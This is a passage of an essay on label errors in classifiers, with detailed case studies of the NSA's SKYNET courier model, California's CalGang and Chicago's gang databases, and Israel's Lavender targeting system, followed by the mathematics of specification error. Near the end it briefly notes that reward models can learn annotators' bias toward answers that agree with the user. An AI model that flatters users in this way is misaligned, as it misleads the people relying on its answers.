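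Published results may also overstate how well these methods work more generally. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that many developers tune their methods on a validation set that includes known negatives, which real users don't have. In the paper's own comparison, no method was best in every case, and some early, simple ones did well. *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on complex data, leading methods still perform much worse than classifiers trained with full labels, with a gap of 14.26 per cent on one set of images.

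Most of this work relaxes only one of Elkan and Noto's two assumptions. It allows some members to be easier to notice than others, but still assumes that everyone on the list is a member.

### When some of the positives are not members

That second assumption is the most likely to fail when the category is contested. Suppose the agency finds its list too short and adds people who work in the organisation's offices, until half the positives are staff. It might do this carelessly, or because someone believes that working for the organisation makes a person part of it. Journalists have reported a similar mix in the training data for Lavender, the Israeli army's system for marking suspected militants.

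The effect follows from Bayes' rule. A person's score is the share of the population on the list multiplied by the ratio of their pattern's frequency among the positives to its frequency in the whole population, so the pattern with the higher ratio gets the higher score.

| Positive examples | Pattern M | Pattern G | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members only | 30% ÷ 0.825% = 36.4 | 20% ÷ 1.885% = 10.6 | M |
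| Half members, half staff | 16% ÷ 0.825% = 19.4 | 40% ÷ 1.885% = 21.2 | G |

People's behaviour is the same in both rows. M is still a much better sign of membership than G, which is mainly a sign of working in an office, but the classifier now ranks G higher. G overtakes M once staff make up about 47 per cent of the positives.

An agency that flags everyone with pattern M reaches 3,000 members and 5,250 other people. If it flags everyone with pattern G instead, it reaches only 2,000 members, along with 12,000 staff and 4,850 people unconnected to the organisation. Only 10.6 per cent of these 18,850 people are members, but 74 per cent are members or staff and so fit the loose label, compared with 41 per cent of those with pattern M. An evaluation that used the loose label would therefore score G above M, even though G is the worse sign of membership.

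The b(x) from the first section is no longer zero, and it differs between patterns. If the list has 100 members and 100 staff, a non-member has a 0.36 per cent chance of being on it with pattern G and a 0.04 per cent chance with pattern M. Dividing every score by a constant cannot correct this, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

Under a loose definition that includes the staff, G is the better pattern and the classifier has worked correctly. The agency makes an error if it trains on that definition and then treats the people it flags as members in the strict sense.

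### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The US National Security Agency, which collects communications intelligence, tested a real system of this type. Its leaked slides, *SKYNET* (2012), reported on by The Intercept (2015), describe an experiment in finding people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The agency had "a handful" of couriers' phones and wanted to find others used in similar ways among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. It calculated 80 features for each phone from records of calls and locations, and deliberately did not trace who had called the known couriers.

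The analysts had seven known couriers. They held out one at a time, trained a model to distinguish the other six couriers' phones from ordinary phones, and checked how highly it scored the seventh. They used 100,000 randomly drawn phones as the ordinary ones, assuming that none belonged to targets. Their first model measured how similar a phone was to the average courier's. The second was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They set the threshold so that the model missed half the couriers, then counted how many of the random phones it flagged.

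| Training positives | Model | False alarms at 50% missed | Same rate among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known couriers | Distance from the average | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| Known couriers | Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Known couriers and phones from reports | Random forest | 0.008% | 4,400 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent is much lower than 20 per cent, but it still means wrongly flagging 99,000 phones. If there were 1,000 couriers (an invented number) and the model found half of them, about one in 200 flagged phones would belong to a courier.

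Assuming that the random phones were innocent is a smaller problem than how the known couriers were selected. Couriers are so rare that 100,000 random phones would contain few or none, and Wang and colleagues show that treating unlabeled cases as negatives is a sound way to compare two models when the known positives are a random draw. Here, the known positives were couriers the agency had already managed to identify, rather than a random draw. If several of them worked the same route, a model trained on the other six could easily find each of those, but it might miss a courier with different habits.

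Seven couriers is also a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random, a threshold that missed half of them could miss anywhere from about 18 to 82 per cent of couriers in general. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that a random forest is a good algorithm but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his harsher criticism of the agency's results if it had trained and tested on the same records. The agency did not do this with the couriers, because it left each one out of training when testing on it. The slides are less clear about the ordinary phones. If the same 100,000 phones had also been used as negatives in training, the reported false-alarm rate would be too low.

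### Adding phones with "interesting" travel

To get more positive examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. They added these phones to the known couriers and retrained the random forest. The false-alarm rate fell from 0.18 to 0.008 per cent.

The operational definition of a courier had changed a great deal. A positive example could now be any mobile phone that appeared in a report containing the word "courier", if its movements had caught an analyst's attention. A report about a courier might also mention his landlord, his brother or a shopkeeper he telephoned. If the brother drove a lorry between cities, his phone could pass the filter, while a real courier's phone might not if he seldom travelled.

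The filter also made the reasoning circular. The analysts had already noticed that the known couriers travelled more than most people, and the model's inputs included travel. They then chose new positives partly for their travel, trained the model on them, and took it as encouraging when the model found more phones with "courier-like" travel patterns. A model trained on such phones would find more of them whether or not their owners were couriers.

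How far this undermines the 0.008 per cent depends on which phones the analysts counted when measuring misses. If they included the added phones, the test became easier, because phones chosen for unusual travel are easier to tell from random ones. If they still counted only the original seven, the fall in the false alarm rate is better evidence, since the extra examples did help the model find known couriers. The slides don't show which they did. Either way, 0.008 per cent of 100,000 is eight phones, so the estimate of 4,400 false alarms among 55 million is rough. Chance alone would allow anything from about 1,900 to 8,700.

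The slides also give the number of high-scoring phones that were "tasked", meaning that the agency had already chosen them for surveillance. After the addition, that number rose from one to six among the top 100 phones and from five to 21 among the top 500. The analysts took the rise in the top 500 as a sign that they were on the right track. These increases are some evidence that the model found phones of interest to the agency. But analysts may have chosen those phones for surveillance because of the same reports or the same kind of travel, and being of interest is a much looser category than being a courier.

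The other measure, the mean reciprocal rank, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the analysts added the new phones. It is the average of 1 divided by each courier's position in the ranked list, so higher is better. With seven couriers, the value would be about 1/14 if one ranked second and the other six were far down the list. A drop in one phone's rank could explain the fall, so it doesn't prove that the new positives made the model worse at recognizing real couriers. Still, the summary slide gives the improved false-alarm rate next to the mean reciprocal rank from before the addition, about 1/10.

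### A journalist near the top of the list

Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists his employer and his terrorist watch list number, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders. He later told an American court that he had no association with al-Qaeda, and that his work required him to travel where terrorists were active and to talk often with people connected to them.

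The slides don't show that the model labeled him a terrorist. He may have been on the watch list before anyone computed a score, and The Intercept (2015) described the basis for the designation as unclear. His case shows why phone records are weak evidence of membership. A reporter who visits militants may travel much as their couriers do, but for a different reason. He can fit the pattern without belonging to the group, like the office staff with pattern G.

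No public evidence shows that high scores alone led to drone strikes, though many readers of the slides assumed that high scores led to strikes. Popular Science puts the number of people killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below 99,000, and infers that the government was not treating every match as a threat. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* says analysts and commanders much more likely used such tools as one source among several, but that outsiders cannot know without more transparency.

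Zaidan sued the US government because he believed it had put him on a list of people to be killed. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted for the sake of argument that he was on a SKYNET list, but found it speculative to conclude that he was also on a "Kill List". He had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a strike, so the court dismissed his claim. The court ruled only on his allegations and never examined how the agency used its scores.

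The slides are good evidence of how an intelligence agency chose its positive examples, but not of what happened to the people its model flagged. If the scores were only advisory, an analyst could have noticed that Zaidan was a reporter and disregarded his score. Even then, the article in Just Security raises the concern that analysts who rely on phone records may come to judge people by their associations instead of by what they have done. Under the laws of war, membership of a suspect network is not enough to make someone a lawful target, since a civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in hostilities.

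## When contact with a group counts as membership

The NSA's analysts deliberately ignored who had called the known couriers, but police in California use contact to help define gang membership. One of their official reasons for listing someone as a gang member is that an officer saw the person with somebody already on the list.

Contact with gang members is reasonable evidence of membership, because members spend time with one another, but they also spend time with brothers, neighbours and barbers who may not be members. If contact is only a feature, a developer can check how often people who have it turn out to be members. If contact also helps to decide the label, the developer can no longer check this, because some people are labelled members on the basis of that contact.

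### Two criteria out of ten

CalGang is a database that California law enforcement agencies have used since the late 1990s to share information about suspected gang members. In November 2015 it held records on more than 150,000 people. According to the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), an officer normally had to affirm that a person met at least two of ten criteria before listing them as a gang member. One criterion was enough if the person admitted membership in an interview about jail housing. Agencies could also list someone as an "affiliate" if an officer had seen them with a documented member and suspected them of involvement in crime.

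The auditor took 100 people from the database, 25 for each of four agencies, and looked in the police files for evidence of every criterion entered against them.

| Criterion | Share of first entries using it | Entries checked | Without adequate support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted being a member | 58% | 136 | 31 (23%) |
| Seen with documented members | 44% | 98 | 28 (29%) |
| Gang tattoos | 43% | 104 | 16 (15%) |
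| Seen in gang areas | 30% | 63 | 6 (10%) |
| Gang dress | 25% | 33 | 7 (21%) |
| Jail interview | 24% | 35 | 3 (9%) |
| Arrested for a typical gang offence | 11% | 70 | 29 (41%) |
| Gang symbols or hand signs | 7% | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| Named by a reliable source | 6% | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Named by an untested informant | 1% | 1 | 0 |

Of the 563 entries, 131 (23 per cent) lacked support. Based on the evidence in their files, 13 of the 100 people should not have been in the database. The auditor took the same number of people from each agency regardless of its size, so the 13 per cent is not an estimate for the whole state. Seven of the 13 came from the Sonoma County Sheriff's Office.

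For the 28 unsupported sightings, the files did not identify the person's companions as gang members, and some recorded no companions at all. One man was in CalGang partly because he had supposedly admitted in jail that he belonged to a gang. The record of that interview shows that he denied being a current member and asked not to live with the gang. The only criterion with any support was association, because an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had left.

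Some of the agencies' explanations were circular. Sonoma's administrator defended counting one man's arrest as gang-related because "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime", but the arrest was supposed to help show that he was a gang member. In Los Angeles, an administrator explained that the "reliable source" in one entry was the officer who had decided to list the person.

The audit was also fairly lenient. If an officer had written that a tattoo or jacket was gang-related, the auditor accepted it. For "gang areas", the auditor accepted the administrators' judgement even when the officer had recorded nothing about the area, which probably explains the low figure of 10 per cent. The 23 per cent therefore measures noise in the records. It is weak evidence of how many of the people were gang members, since a well-documented sighting of a teenager with his listed cousin counts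 as supported.

### How one listing leads to another

A hypothetical 17-year-old, Luis, lives on the same street as his cousin Marco, who is listed in CalGang. Under the 2016 criteria, an officer who saw them talking on the corner could record both that Luis was with a documented member and that he was in a gang area, which are two separate criteria. CalGang's managers had also adopted federal rules that require reasonable suspicion of crime, but three of the four agencies let a single officer or analyst decide whom to add. Once Luis is listed, a friend seen with him also meets a criterion.

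Let r be the average number of people whom each listed person brings onto the list through association. If police list 100 people on independent evidence, those 100 bring in 100r more, who bring in 100r², and so on. When r is below 1, the total is

100 / (1 − r).

With r at 0.5, the list grows to 200, and half the people on it are there by association. If ten of the original 100 were mistakes, those mistakes lead to another ten people being listed. With r at 1 or more, the list would keep growing until officers ran out of new people to see.

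Agencies removed more people from CalGang than they added in every year from 2011 to 2015, which suggests that r was below 1. But the auditor counted each criterion separately, so the figures can't show how many people would have stayed off the list without the association criterion.

Association could also keep people on the list. An entry expired after five years unless police added a new criterion, which restarted the five-year period. If two listed brothers had both left their gang but still met for lunch, police could use those meetings as a reason to renew both entries.

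### CalGang after the audit

California's legislature responded in 2017 by putting the state's Department of Justice in charge of CalGang, and detailed regulations followed in 2020. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Gang databases* (2026) describes the current rules. To be listed, a person must meet two of eight criteria within a year, and officers must reasonably suspect that the person actively and knowingly takes part in a gang with a pattern of crime, or willfully helps its members commit felonies. A supervisor must review each entry. Agencies may not list children under 13, and anyone listed can ask for removal and then go to court. The state also told agencies to remove people listed because of jail classification, visits to gang neighbourhoods or an untested informant.

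Association is still a criterion, but the circumstances must now indicate gang affiliation. Presence at a "gang-related address" is another criterion, but an address no longer qualifies only because a listed person lives there. These changes would probably have kept the man in the garage off the list, and Luis would have a better chance of staying off it.

Under the association rule, the companion may be someone already in CalGang or someone "in the process of being entered". Read literally, the second option allows an officer who stops two unlisted friends to count each as the other's gang associate. Each would still have to meet a second criterion, and a supervisor might object, but the wording doesn't require independent evidence that either of them is a member.

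Better rules also depend on officers keeping honest records. LAist (2020) reported in July that three Los Angeles officers faced charges of falsifying records after the discovery that police had wrongly identified people as gang members. The city's police department withdrew from CalGang, and the state's attorney general blocked access to the department's entries, nearly a quarter of the almost 80,000 names then in the system.

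By 30 September 2025 the database had shrunk to 9,948 records, according to the California Department of Justice, and some people have more than one record. The department also reported that 117 gangs failed an audit, mostly because they did not meet the definition of a gang. When a gang fails, agencies must remove both the gang and its members. A person's label therefore depends on an earlier decision about the group. In 2016 the State Auditor examined nine gangs and found that agencies had justification for only one of them when they entered it.

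The rules cover only databases that agencies share, so the fall from 150,000 to fewer than 10,000 does not show that Californian police now call fewer people gang members. State senator Akilah Weber Pierson, who proposed a bill to extend the rules to every gang database, says that the number of agencies entering records in CalGang fell from 214 to 19 and that many switched to their own lists. A committee held the bill on 14 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1210* (2026), so those lists remain outside the rules.

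The California Police Chiefs Association opposed the bill, partly because it would cover detectives' case notes. It also objected to a change in the definition of a gang, because many gangs are loose networks with no formal hierarchy. That looseness is the best argument for the association criterion. A loose network has no membership cards or oaths, so regularly spending time with its members may be much of what belonging to it means. On that view, police who list Luis after seeing him with Marco every evening have recorded his membership correctly. On a narrower view, he belongs only if he takes part in the gang's crimes, and more careful paperwork won't settle which view is right.

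### Thousands of entries without a reason

Chicago's records were less orderly than California's. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's "Gang Database"* (2021) restates the results of a 2019 audit, which found gang information in at least 18 forms and record systems. In one set, the Gang Arrest Cards, the police had designated 134,242 people as gang members, 95 per cent of them Black or Latino. The police did not tell people about the designation, had no appeals process and did not regularly delete old entries.

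Techdirt's *Chicago PD's Gang Database Is A Horrific Mess* (2019) quotes the audit's further findings that 15,648 people, about 12 per cent, had no card giving a reason for their designation, and 15,174 had no card naming a gang. Where officers recorded no reason, an auditor has nothing to check, whereas in California an auditor could at least look for the companion in a police file.

ProPublica reported that officers also identified thousands of people as gang members without arresting them or accusing them of a crime, often on forms filled in during street stops. Other agencies relied heavily on these records, and immigration authorities alone searched them more than 32,000 times.

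Eddie Johnson, then the police superintendent, replied that gang information was vital to reducing violence in Chicago. He accepted most of the findings and promised audits and an appeals process, but rejected a public evaluation of whether the database was useful, which would have been the best support for his claim. By March 2021 the replacement system was still not running, and the inspector general found that the department had not explained how it would keep the information more accurate than before. Officers had told the inspector general's staff that a gang designation often becomes inaccurate as soon as someone records it.

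### From a police list to a training set

The misuse these audits found involved people looking up names, for example to use CalGang entries in court cases and job screening. Neither audit's published findings include a developer training a classifier on the lists, so what follows is a risk, not a documented use.

A developer who wanted to predict gang membership would find the lists convenient, because they already contain thousands of people marked "yes". Suppose, with invented numbers, that police list half of all real members. They also wrongly list 2 per cent of non-members who have no listed relatives and 20 per cent of those who do, because officers keep seeing the relatives together. Two young men each have a 5 per cent chance of being a member, and only one has a listed brother. By the equation in the first section, their chances of having a positive label are

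0.5 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 4.4 per cent without a listed brother,

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 21.5 per cent with one.

A classifier that learned the labels perfectly would rate the man with a listed brother almost five times as risky. Having a brother in a gang may well raise a person's chance of joining, and a good classifier should take that into account. But a classifier trained on this list cannot separate the brother's influence from the officers' habit of listing people they see together.

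If the list records its reasons, as CalGang does, a developer can drop everyone who would not qualify without the association criterion. This makes the label stricter but leaves mainly people who have gang tattoos or admitted membership, and members who are less open about belonging may behave differently. A developer using Chicago's cards could not do this for the 15,648 people listed without a reason.

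### What officers said about Lavender

The best-known account of a loosely defined group in training data concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (April 2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to select people for attack.

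Lavender reportedly gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns from data on known operatives and looks for similar people in the rest of the population. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

The army had previously reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could bomb in their homes. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, it extended the term to operatives of any rank in Hamas's military wing. Unlike concept creep, this change was deliberate. It also created a shortage of examples. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. The known operatives were therefore unlikely to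 be typical of the junior ones the army now wanted to find.

A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told the magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. He objected that these people might become targets, and that the system, because it learned from their communications, would also give higher scores to other civilians who communicated in similar ways.

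The office staff in the earlier example had the same effect. A rescue worker may phone colleagues at all hours, call police officers and go to the sites of recent air strikes. An ambulance driver with no tie to Hamas may fit the same pattern.

Association could also count toward membership through the model's features. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" similar to Lavender, though it does not name Lavender. The book suggests raising a person's rating for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or for often changing phones or addresses. One officer pointed out that people in Gaza change phones all the time in wartime.

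The same officer asked whether the category covered people who help Hamas without a salary or people who have left it. A developer has to answer both questions before marking anyone as positive, and different answers would produce different training data.

### A lower threshold is a different error

B. also described pressure from above to produce more targets. He said that on days when too few people scored high enough, the army attacked at a lower threshold. At times it defined an operative more broadly, and the system then flagged civil defence workers and police officers, who in his view helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

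B. treats the threshold and the definition as the same thing. Either can put a civil defence worker on the list, but they need different remedies, as these invented scores show.

| Positive examples in training | Fighter | Civil defence worker | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters only | 85 | 45 | 5 |
| Fighters and civil defence workers | 80 | 82 | 5 |

With the scores in the upper row, a threshold of 70 selects only the fighter. Lowering it to 40 adds the civil defence worker, and raising it again removes him. With the scores in the lower row, a threshold of 70 selects both men, and raising it to 81 removes only the fighter. No threshold selects the fighter alone, because the loose label has led the model to rank the civil defence worker above him. To fix this, the army would have to remove the civil defence workers from the positive examples and retrain.

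### Where the 90 per cent came from

About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90 per cent accurate in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved it for general use, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name.

The sample was large enough for a rough estimate. If it had 300 people, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 86 and 93 per cent. The definition of a correct result matters more than the sample size. Affiliation with Hamas is a broader category than membership of its military wing, although B. took the remaining 10 per cent to be people who were not in the military wing. If 75 of every 100 people selected were fighters, 15 were civilian employees of the Hamas government and 10 had no connection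 to Hamas, the system would be 90 per cent accurate for affiliation but 75 per cent accurate for fighters. Checkers who used the same loose definition as the training data would have counted the 15 civilian employees as correct.

The figure also applies only to the threshold staff were using when they drew the sample. People just above a lower threshold are less likely to be operatives than people near the top. If the first 20,000 people selected were 90 per cent correct and the next 17,000 only 60 per cent correct, the list of 37,000 would contain 8,800 mistakes, or 24 per cent. (These numbers are invented too.) Multiplying 37,000 by 10 per cent and reporting 3,700 people as misidentified would be wrong.

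### The army's denial and the officers' defence

The Israeli military rejected the magazine's account. Its spokesperson denied that such a kill list existed or that the army used artificial intelligence to incriminate people, and called the systems "auxiliary tools" for officers. The spokesperson said an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate under the army's directives and international law.

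Several sources described a different practice for junior targets. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly checking that the target was a man, because the military wings have no women. The army's statement describes its rules, and the officers describe what they did, so the rules could have existed without being followed. The officers are anonymous and outsiders cannot check their accounts, but they worked with the system, and some of what they said reflects badly on them. Whether analysts reviewed each name is a separate question from whose data trained the system.

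Some of the officers defended relying on the statistics. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that the machine "did it coldly". This argument is serious because grief and anger distort judgement, and the New York bail study suggests that a model can be more consistent than experienced judges. But a consistent system still selects the wrong people if it applies a loose definition. In the bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues also compared the model with judges on an outcome that courts had recorded, and no comparable test of Lavender against intelligence analysts is public.

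Another officer argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that in war one has to accept the system's margin of error. In the terms of the first section, he was saying that a missed militant is worse than a false alarm. That is hard to accept, because two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. At that rate, a strike on one false positive could kill a whole family without removing a single fighter, so the threshold should be very high.

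### What Human Rights Watch could establish

Human Rights Watch examined Lavender and three other Israeli military tools using official statements, press reports, interviews and material the army had published, apparently by mistake. Its account of Lavender's method is partly an inference from a February 2023 presentation, in which Unit 8200's head of data science described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that used positive-unlabeled learning. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

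Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Without access to Lavender, it also could not determine which data raised a person's score. Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank as terrorist organisations and detained people for belonging to them. Human Rights Watch warns that civilians would be more likely to become targets if the army used similarly broad definitions in training. This is a reason to worry about the label, but it does not independently confirm what the magazine's source said about the training data.

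Positive-unlabeled learning can rank people well when the known positives are real members and a fair sample of them, so Human Rights Watch goes too far in saying that the technique relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". The criticism is stronger when applied to a system whose positives reportedly included civil defence workers, especially if officers treated a high score as sufficient proof.

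### Who may be a target

Legal definitions of membership also conflict. Guidance published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 counts people as members of a non-state armed group only if their continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting. Under this definition, a man who keeps the group's accounts remains a civilian. Critics object that this favours armed groups over regular armies, since a soldier who keeps an army's accounts is a lawful target. They would count anyone who belongs to the group's armed wing.

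A developer could turn either view into a label, but the accountant would be a positive example only under the broader one. Even that view is limited to the armed wing. Working at a Hamas-run ministry would not make someone a member, although a particular employee might also be a fighter. Under both views, a developer would therefore need evidence about each ministry employee or civil defence worker before including them.

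One of the magazine's sources, A., considered it clearly lawful to kill a Hamas soldier but objected to killing many civilians along with him. He said officers could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, which would include people who had since left Hamas. Human Rights Watch says the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian, and argues that scoring a whole population for suspicion works against that presumption. A score need not do so if analysts treat it as a lead, but the magazine's sources said they treated it as an order, which leaves no room for the presumption.

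### Which errors belong to the label

The sources described several faults that can end in the same strike on the wrong person.

| Reported fault | Type of error | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil defence workers and ministry staff among the training examples | Label | Remove them and retrain |
| Lower scores accepted on days with few targets | Threshold | Raise the threshold |
| A relative or stranger carrying the target's phone | Phone attribution | Establish who has the phone now |
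| Confusion with an operative of the same name | Identification | Check other personal details |
| A 20-second check that the target is male | Review | Examine the evidence for each person |

Only the fault in the top row is a specification error, and the evidence for it is among the weakest because the claim about the training data comes from one source. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to someone else, such as a son or older brother. If he is right, a perfect definition of a Hamas fighter would have prevented only a minority of the mistakes that officers noticed.

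Officers may not have noticed mistakes in the label. Anyone who thinks "Hamas operative" includes civil defence workers would count a civil defence worker as a correct result, so B.'s estimate probably undercounts such cases. It is easier to see that a man answering someone else's phone is the wrong man, but phone errors can also get into the label. If the army trained Lavender on a phone that an operative had passed to his brother, the brother's calls became a positive example.

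The army could find out how much the loose label affected the rankings by retraining the system without the ministry staff and civil defence workers, then comparing where similar people ranked before and after. If civil defence workers dropped far below the fighters, the label had pushed them up. If they stayed near the top, their phone records resemble those of fighters, and the army would need other evidence to tell them apart.

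## Does testing, more data or human review reveal a bad label?

The army would need a reason to suspect the label before it retrained Lavender on a stricter one. Developers often expect such a reason to emerge during normal work, when the classifier does badly in a test, more data come in, or a reviewer notices the wrong people on the list. Lavender was tested, but the checkers may have used the same definition as the training label, in which case the 90 per cent result could not show whether that definition was wrong.

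### The part of the error that training cannot reach

Write f(x) for a model's score, p(x) for P(Y = 1 | x) and p*(x) for P(Y* = 1 | x). The distance from the score to the truth is never greater than the distance from the score to the label plus the distance from the label to the truth:

|f(x) − p*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − p(x)| + |p(x) − p*(x)|

This is the triangle inequality, and because it holds for every case it also holds on average. The first term on the right is the error in fitting the label. The second is the specification error, and by the equation in the first section it equals

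|b(x) · [1 − p*(x)] − [1 − a(x)] · p*(x)|,

the difference between the positives that the label wrongly adds and those it misses. The model does not appear in this expression. More cases labeled in the same way, or a better learning procedure, can reduce the first term to nothing and leave the second exactly as it was.

The inequality only limits how large the error can be, so a smaller first term doesn't guarantee a better score. The pupil at the school with tutors was 50 per cent likely to be struggling but had a 7.5 per cent chance of a positive label. A model trained on very few pupils might give this pupil a score of 12 per cent. With ten times the data, it might give 7.5 per cent, exactly the chance of a positive label. The bound would fall from 47 points to 42.5, but the score's distance from the true 50 per cent would rise from 38 points to 42.5, because the earlier error happened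 to move the score towards the truth.

A large second term is not always a serious problem, because the ranking can still be right, and a hospital with a fixed number of places may need only the ranking.

### What a held-out test measures

A common test on held-back cases takes the average squared difference between the score and the label. This average splits into two parts:

E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − p)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

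The first part is the fitting error again, and the second is how unpredictable the label is even for a perfect model. Neither part contains p*, so two school districts that used the same column would get the same result even if they meant quite different things by "struggling". For the same reason, evaluating on the loose label in the earlier invented example gave 74 per cent, although only 10.6 per cent of the people flagged were members.

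To learn anything about p*, a developer has to bring in something else, such as the other outcomes used in the discriminant validity test. If no other record exists, Guerdan and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis, which works out how wrong the label would have to be before a conclusion failed. Rearranging the equation from the first section gives

p* = (p − b) / (a − b).

Suppose 5 per cent of pupils who aren't struggling get the label anyway (b), and the model gives a pupil a score of 7.5 per cent. If the label catches 10 per cent of struggling pupils, there is a 50 per cent chance that this pupil is struggling. If it catches 40 per cent, the chance is 7 per cent. A school that doesn't know which rate is closer to the truth can't tell whether this pupil needs help, however well the model did in testing.

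### More data from a biased source

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested the common advice to fix an unfair model by collecting more data. They used active learning, in which a program selects the cases for people to label next. Some of the five methods they compared select cases whose predictions are uncertain, and some are also designed to close the gap in accuracy between groups.

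The researchers' first dataset came from the 1994 American census. The label was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which was true of about a third of the men and a tenth of the women. The researchers imagined the construct as something like deserving that income, and simulated it by changing randomly chosen women from negative to positive until the two rates matched. They began with ten labeled people, added more one at a time, up to 200, and checked the model against both the label and the construct.

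With a method designed for fairness, the model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the label, and the gap shrank as data was added. It was less accurate for women when measured against the construct, and that gap grew. A method that used the label to find the worse-served group and collect more data from it could therefore have chosen men.

The second dataset had 1,471 Twitter posts, some in African American English. The researchers took the biased label for each post from whichever of its roughly ten annotators was most biased against that dialect. They used an earlier majority vote, by people told to judge posts in context, to represent the construct. In both datasets, the method that looked fairest when measured against the label was the least fair when measured against the construct.

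The bound helps explain this. In the census simulation, the label and the construct are identical for men, so more data brings the model closer to the truth about them. For women, it brings the model closer to a label that misses most of the positives.

The size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary projects. Nothing in a woman's census record could show whether the researchers had changed her label, so even a model trained on the construct would have misclassified many of these women. Part of the gap therefore comes from the simulation. The Twitter labels were a deliberate worst case. Li and colleagues also say that their results do not make data collection unproductive in general, but the results do show that a team's fairness figures can improve while the real gap widens.

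Later research on language models suggests that the kind of error matters more than the amount. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its scores to improve a chatbot. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and added random noise that reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels. The best quality they could reach still rose slowly with more data, roughly following the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that grows by only 40 per cent over that range. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found reward models fairly robust when 30 per cent of labels were flipped at random.

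Real mistakes are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests. If annotators also share a bias, such as preferring answers that agree with the user, collecting more of their judgments will only measure that bias more precisely. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) concludes that no amount of preference data can remove this bias. That seems right for data collected in the same way, but different instructions or annotators could reduce the bias.

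### When a reviewer adds evidence

A person can notice a specification error because they don't have to use the label's definition. Suppose a program flags 100 patients as high-need because it predicts that their care will be expensive. One nurse checks the bills and confirms that 95 are expensive. Another reads the charts, without seeing the scores, and judges that 60 need extra care. Only the second nurse's review tests the label, because it uses different evidence to assess need itself, whereas the first shows that the billing data are accurate.

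Even the second nurse sees only the patients the program flagged. If the label misses patients who are ill but whose care costs little, she won't see them, so she also needs a random sample of the patients the program didn't flag.

Some reviewers have evidence that the model lacks. Guerdan and colleagues describe a social worker who hears details of a child's situation over the telephone and a doctor with a new test result. But reviewers may not use this evidence to correct the label. In the hospital study, doctors knew their patients but corrected little of the bias when enrolling them.

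Experiments could show when reviewers catch such errors, but few researchers have run them. Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 experiments on people who make decisions with an algorithm's help. Of these, 66 relied on the assumptions that the label matched the construct it was meant to measure, that people had no information the model lacked, and that decisions had no effect on outcomes. In one, participants estimated the number of jellybeans, which has an undisputed correct answer.

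The six exceptions each dealt with part of the problem. Two, on house prices, examined what happens when people have information the model lacks. One was the jury method for toxic comments, and another looked at biased selection in hiring. The last two concerned court decisions, where a risk score leaves out other things a judge cares about, such as the value of a defendant's freedom. In one of these, Green and Chen found that seeing a risk score can change how people weigh risk against other aims. This is worrying for human review because a reviewer who starts with a broader idea of the decision may adopt the label's narrower one.

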